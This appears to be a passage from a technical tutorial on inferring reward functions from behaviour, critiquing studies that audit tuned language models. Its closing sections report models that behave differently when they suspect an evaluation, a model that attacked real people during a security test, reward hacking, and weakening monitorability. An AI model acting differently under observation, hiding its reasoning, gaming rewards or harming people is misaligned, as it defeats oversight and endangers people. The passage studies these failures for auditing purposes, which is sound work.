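The distance also depends on where we compare the rewards. Gleave and colleagues built a misleading reward that matched the true one in a maze except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it was higher than at the goal. The distance between the two rewards was 0.017 along random walks and 0.00005 along an expert's paths, since neither often reached the spot. With a mixture of both kinds of path, it was 0.40. An agent trained on the misleading reward scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true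 reward.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC, by comparing everywhere, evaluates learned rewards on moves unlike any in their training data, where their values are inaccurate. The paper introduces DARD, a distance that uses the real effects of actions.

The distances in *STARC* use those effects too, and ignore differences that average out over the next state, as in the example of rain and sunshine. The version that the researchers tested most takes each reward function, subtracts the present state's value under a fixed policy, adds the discounted value of the next state, and averages over the possible next states. It then divides each result by its overall size and measures the difference between the two results. Two reward functions are at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees a small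 worst-case loss, and a large distance guarantees that some change of policy is an improvement under one reward function but a substantial loss under the other. EPIC lacks the second guarantee.

In random worlds with 32 states and 4 actions, the researchers compared the distances between 49,152 pairs of rewards with the losses they caused. The correlation was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the STARC version. But a STARC distance holds for only one environment, so two draws that are close in the laboratory may be far apart elsewhere.

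Sampling error is a bigger problem when we use these distances to measure spread. In a simulated robot arm, the researchers estimated the STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it as about 0.90, although the true distance is 0. Their estimate for the reward and its exact opposite was 1.71. They attribute the error to noise, which can only add to a distance. The estimates were still in the correct order, but if we computed such distances between posterior draws, we could mistake the noise for uncertainty about the objective. We can measure the noise by computing the distance between each draw and a shaped copy of itself, and report it next to the spread.

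The trajectory alignment coefficient is a simpler measure of how similarly two rewards rank the same recorded behaviours, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) both use it. The second paper uses it instead of training a policy on each reward, because training would take a lot of computation and would test only the behaviour that a reward ranks highest. Shaping can change the ranking if the recorded behaviours start or end in different places, so the researcher should compare behaviours with the same start and end.

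### A checklist for the figure

1. Remove from each draw whatever the behaviour model leaves undetermined, and only then summarise. Mark the reference point and the unit.
2. Draw some whole curves on top of any band, and state whether the band is pointwise or simultaneous.
3. Write in the caption whether the spread is the researcher's uncertainty or real variation in the reward.
4. Use a separate colour for each form of cost that the data cannot exclude.
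5. Show the best responses next to the costs, as dots if they form more than one group.
6. If someone will act on the result, show the distribution of losses and where the decision would change.
7. Test on simulated agents whether the intervals contain the truth as often as they should.

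## Apply the checks to a language model

A language model continues a text, called the prompt, one word or part of a word at a time. The continuation, called the completion, is the model's behaviour, so we can try to infer an objective from completions as we did from slides. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of existing text, then tune it, often by rewarding completions that a separate program, the reward model, scores highly. Outsiders can usually collect the tuned model's completions but cannot see the reward used to tune it.

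In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) try to infer that reward from a model's completions and to measure how much uncertainty about it remains. They tuned their models with a known reward, so their experiments are a recovery test like the ones for the puck.

### Guessing which model wrote a text

For each prompt, the method pairs a completion from the tuned model with one from its untuned version. Each completion counts as a single action, like one slide, so there are no later states and no potential shaping. A fixed program turns a completion o into a list of features φ(o), which here are averages of a language model's internal activity as it reads the text. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(o) = θ·φ(o), with unknown weights θ.

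The behaviour model is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that the tuned model's completion o⁺ beats the untuned model's completion o⁻ as

1/(1 + exp(−α[R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)]))

This is the softmax rule for two options, with temperature 1/α. The researchers fix α because the pairs can determine only the product of α and the weights.

Nobody actually chose between the two completions, so it is not obvious why this rule should apply. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from a common form of tuning, which maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the tuned model has drifted from the untuned one. If the tuning fully succeeds, the models' probabilities for a completion o to a prompt p satisfy

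P_tuned(o|p) = P_untuned(o|p) × exp(R(p,o)/β) / Z(p)

where Z(p) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now suppose someone shows us the two completions without labels. By this formula, the odds that the tuned model wrote the first one are exp((R₁ − R₂)/β), where R₁ and R₂ are the two rewards. That is the Bradley–Terry model with α = 1/β, so fitting the reward amounts to learning to guess which model wrote which text.

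Z(p) cancels in the odds, so the reward could include any function of the prompt, like the puck's g(s). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that people's comparisons likewise identify only differences in reward. The pairs also contain no evidence about anything that tuning left unchanged. If both models always answer in English, we cannot tell how much reward the tuned model would lose by answering in French. Any change from tuning counts as reward, even an accidental one. If unstable training made the model write shorter sentences, the fitted reward would favour short sentences.

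### A posterior in five rounds

The prior gives each weight an independent bell curve centred on zero. The exact posterior has no simple formula, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with a separate, independent bell curve for each weight. A fitting program adjusts the means and variances to bring the approximation as close as it can to the true posterior.

The researchers split the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. After each round they calculate the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures, on a logarithmic scale, the volume of the region where the weights probably lie. If the weights are uncorrelated, it equals the sum of the log variances. They read a fall as less ambiguity and a rise as a sign of conflicting evidence.

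Their models ranged from Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters, to Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion. For the main task they used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 99,000 text openings, and had the models continue each one for about 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The known reward came from a toxicity classifier. On a set of high-risk prompts, tuning cut the share of toxic completions from 12–26 per cent to 2 per cent or less for most models. A second task used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and a reward model for helpfulness.

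| Task and model | Pairs ordered correctly | Good text scores above bad text | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama-3.2-1B | 75.2% | 83% | −897 |
| Toxicity, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 92% | −1,285 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-1B | 72.5% | 70% | −778 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 70% | −1,184 |

The third column is the probability that a randomly chosen good text gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The inferred reward clearly recovers something about toxicity, and it recovers more with the larger model. The larger model makes little difference on helpfulness. One reason may be that the reward depends only on the completion, so "Yes, twice a day" gets the same score whatever the question was.

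The calibration figures are harder to interpret. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Each wrongly ordered pair has a squared gap of at least 0.25, so an error rate of 24.8 per cent should give a score of at least 0.062, but the reported score for the smaller Llama model on toxicity is 0.053. The error rate and the Brier score therefore cannot describe the same probabilities. The researchers may have rescaled the probabilities before measuring calibration.

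Comparing the log-determinants between models also takes care, because each is a sum over all the weights. If the features are the models' full internal vectors, the smaller Llama model has 2,048 weights and the larger has 4,096. On toxicity, the typical variance of a weight would then be exp(−897/2,048), or 0.65, for the smaller model and 0.73 for the larger. The typical weight would therefore be slightly less certain in the larger model, although Bou and colleagues take its lower total log-determinant as evidence that larger models make the reward more identifiable.

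They also compare five rounds with a single round on the smaller model. The log-determinant was −196 after one round and −897 after five, although the share of correctly ordered pairs was about the same. They conclude that updating in rounds reduces the ambiguity. By Bayes' rule, however, the same pairs give the same posterior whether we use them all at once or in batches, so the gap must come from extra data or from the approximation. Extra data could account for most of it. If the 2,048 variances start at 1, a log-determinant of −196 means that one round raises the typical precision (1 divided by the variance) from 1 to about 1.1. Five such rounds would raise it to about 1.5, which gives a log-determinant of about −830.

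### Two features that always move together

To see what the log-determinant can miss, suppose a reward has only two weights, one for politeness and one for caution, and every completion that is more polite than its rival is also more cautious by the same amount. The choices within pairs then depend only on the sum of the weights, so they cannot show whether the tuned model values politeness or caution.

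Let each weight have a prior variance of 1. Suppose we observe 200 pairs in which both features differ by 1 and the outcome is close to a toss-up. With α = 1, each pair carries p(1 − p) = 0.25 units of information about the sum, which makes 50 units in all. The true posterior has the precision matrix

| | Politeness | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 51 | 50 |
| Caution | 50 | 51 |

Inverting this matrix gives each weight a variance of 51/101, so the standard deviation is 0.71. It was 1 before we saw any pairs, and it will never fall below 0.707.

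The closest bell curve without correlations keeps only the diagonal entries. Its variance for each weight is 1/51, which gives a standard deviation of 0.14, the width of a slice.

| Units of evidence | True deviation of each weight | Deviation without correlations | True log-determinant | Log-determinant without correlations | True deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
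| 50 | 0.71 | 0.14 | −4.6 | −7.9 | 1.41 |
| 500 | 0.71 | 0.04 | −6.9 | −12.4 | 1.41 |

The last column never changes, because no pair gives any information about the difference between the weights, but the log-determinant still falls. Leaving out the correlations makes it fall faster. Even the exact value falls without limit, because a ridge loses volume as it gets thinner, even if its length stays the same.

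This is a property of the approximation and the measure, and Bou and colleagues do not report it as a failure. How much it affects their results depends on how strongly their features are correlated. Because their reward is linear, anyone with the data could check this by computing the information matrix for the 2,048 weights on an ordinary laptop. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues would show which combinations of weights the pairs barely constrain. A joint contour plot of two suspect weights would show any ridge directly.

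### Planted words

As a second check, the researchers planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts and tested which signal best identified the resulting completions. The variance of the inferred reward worked best. It was higher for a completion from a prompt with keywords than for one from a clean prompt in 86 to 88 per cent of comparisons. The average reward identified the right completion in 63 to 71 per cent of comparisons, and the toxicity classifier did so in 55 to 58 per cent, which is little better than chance.

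They also found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. The approximation makes a high correlation likely. It ignores correlations between the weights, so the variance is the sum of the squared features, each multiplied by the variance of its weight. Because the researchers scale the features so that each averages zero over the training texts, this sum is a kind of squared distance from the average training text. The variance is therefore a useful warning that a text is unusual.

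It guards less well against a shortcut that was in the pairs from the start. Suppose every harmless completion in the data also ended with a thank-you. A new text with a thank-you would not look unusual, and the fit would show little uncertainty about both weights, as it did for politeness and caution.

### Training a model on the inferred reward

In the last check, Bou and colleagues tuned the original model again with the inferred reward in place of the classifier. Rewards from the second round onward reduced toxicity on new prompts about as much as the classifier had. The first-round reward led the model to avoid toxic words by writing useless fragments such as "Edit. And".

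The failure in the first round shows that this test is harder than ordering new pairs correctly. Tuning pushes a model towards whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything in the pairs, so it can expose errors in the reward that the pairs did not reveal.

Successful retraining shows that the inferred reward is enough to produce this behaviour from this starting model, with this penalty on drift. It does not show that the developers used that reward, because equivalent rewards train the same behaviour. Rewards that are not fully equivalent can also pass this check. In the example, weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 on politeness and caution give every text the same score. They would train the same model unless tuning produced texts that are polite but reckless, which the penalty on drift discourages. The differences could appear later if someone used the reward to tune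 another model or tuned with a weaker penalty.

A match also means little if the original tuning had little effect. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on two Pythia models. In the larger one, the original tuning lowered the share of toxic completions from 6.8 to 6.1 per cent. Tuning with the inferred reward also gave 6.1 per cent, but the untuned model was already close to that. The smaller model is a better test, since the original tuning lowered the share from 5.6 to 4.2 per cent and tuning with the inferred reward lowered it to 4.1.

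### Other attempts

| Study | Whose objective | Form of the reward | What represents the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | A tuned model's | Weighted sum of features | Rewards saved during fitting |
| Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2024) | That of the people behind the training data | Neural network, one reward per word | A bell curve for each reward |
| Bou and colleagues | A tuned model's | Weighted sum of features | A bell curve without correlations |
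| Beigi and colleagues | A tuned model's | Neural network | None, as the fit returns one reward |

Joselowitz and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *The Alignment Auditor*, look for a reward that scores harmless completions above toxic ones by a clear margin. Their best rewards classified 84 per cent of texts correctly for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. They saved a reward after each of 60 passes through the data. For the smaller model, eight of these rewards did about equally well but assigned very different values. Some penalised toxic text heavily, and others mainly rewarded harmless text.

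They regard this variety as a strength, because it may reflect the variety of human preferences. But a single classifier had shaped the model, so the spread reflects only what the data and the fitting method left open. Some of the spread may not be ambiguity worth reporting, because adding a constant to a reward doesn't change behaviour. For example, rewards of −10 for toxic text and 0 for harmless text lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0 and 10. The eight rewards therefore need the same cleaning as draws from a posterior before anyone compares them.

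In *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, Cai and colleagues also infer a distribution over rewards, but they do so from text that people wrote or judged, and they use the result to train a model. Their method builds on AVRIL, the fast approximation whose intervals were too narrow when Bajgar and colleagues tested it. It also assigns a reward to each word, which brings back the ambiguity of sequential decisions. If later rewards count in full, two reward functions that give every complete text the same total are equivalent, so the behaviour cannot determine which words earned the total.

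Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, review how inferred rewards can help tune language models, but do not audit a particular model. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests another comparison, with the models psychologists use to describe how people infer one another's goals from actions and words.

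Beigi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to pick the tuned model's completion out of a set in which the untuned model wrote all the others. The inferred reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward in every setting they tried. When they used it to tune new models and compared these with the original tuned models, the outcome was within two percentage points of an even split. They acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same model and aim only for one that explains what tuning changed.

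They then split the inferred reward into many simpler features and flag those that are unusually active in known examples of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what people wanted. They report that the flagged features detect such outputs with precision above 90 per cent. But an auditor needs examples of the fault beforehand. If a faulty feature always appears together with a harmless one, the fit can divide the credit between them in any proportion, so the auditor may remove the wrong one.

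### Outputs from tests

All these fits use completions to prompts that a researcher chose. If the reward is linear, the pairs constrain its weights only in directions where the paired completions differ. Twenty-token completions of provocative prompts can show how tuning changed the way a model handles insults, but they are little evidence of how it would behave during a day's work with access to someone's files.

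Adding more realistic tests helps only if the model behaves in them as it would in real use. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee models are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of the runs of one test. This does not show that the model concluded it was being tested, or that it acted differently as a result.

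Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43 per cent of the audit records for Mythos 5.2 showed signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. However, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

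Models can behave worse in a test than in real use, even when they suspect a test more often there. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models said they suspected a test in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and 5 to 24 per cent of real ones, yet they respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test.

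The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain part of this gap. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. If we treat the behaviour as a softmax choice, the value of respecting a warning seems to be 0.46 temperature units above that of ignoring it in the first group, and 1.22 units below in the second. Pooling all runs gives a value 0.16 units below, which describes neither group. As with the puck player who expects near targets, a difference in belief looks like a difference in desire. The groups may also differ in other ways, since nobody assigned the guesses at random, and the researchers caution that the match between tests and real cases is only approximate.

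OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. A ranking of models by how much they respect warnings may therefore hold in real use, even when the estimated strength of the preference does not.

Asking a model what it believes does not settle why it acted either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier model, during an AISI security test, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Taken at face value, the written reasoning suggests that the model attacked because of a mistaken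 belief, while the direct answers suggest that it gave little weight to the harm. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Auditors can reduce the problem by sampling from real use. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them. When the task involves tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in these responses can still reveal to the tested model that it is in a test.

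It would also help to fit the runs in which a model suspects a test separately from the others, as with the two light levels. That works only while models write their suspicions down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, find that some of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening faster than they expected. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A model that can do so much without writing it down could also suspect a test without mentioning it, and the auditor would then put that run in the wrong group.
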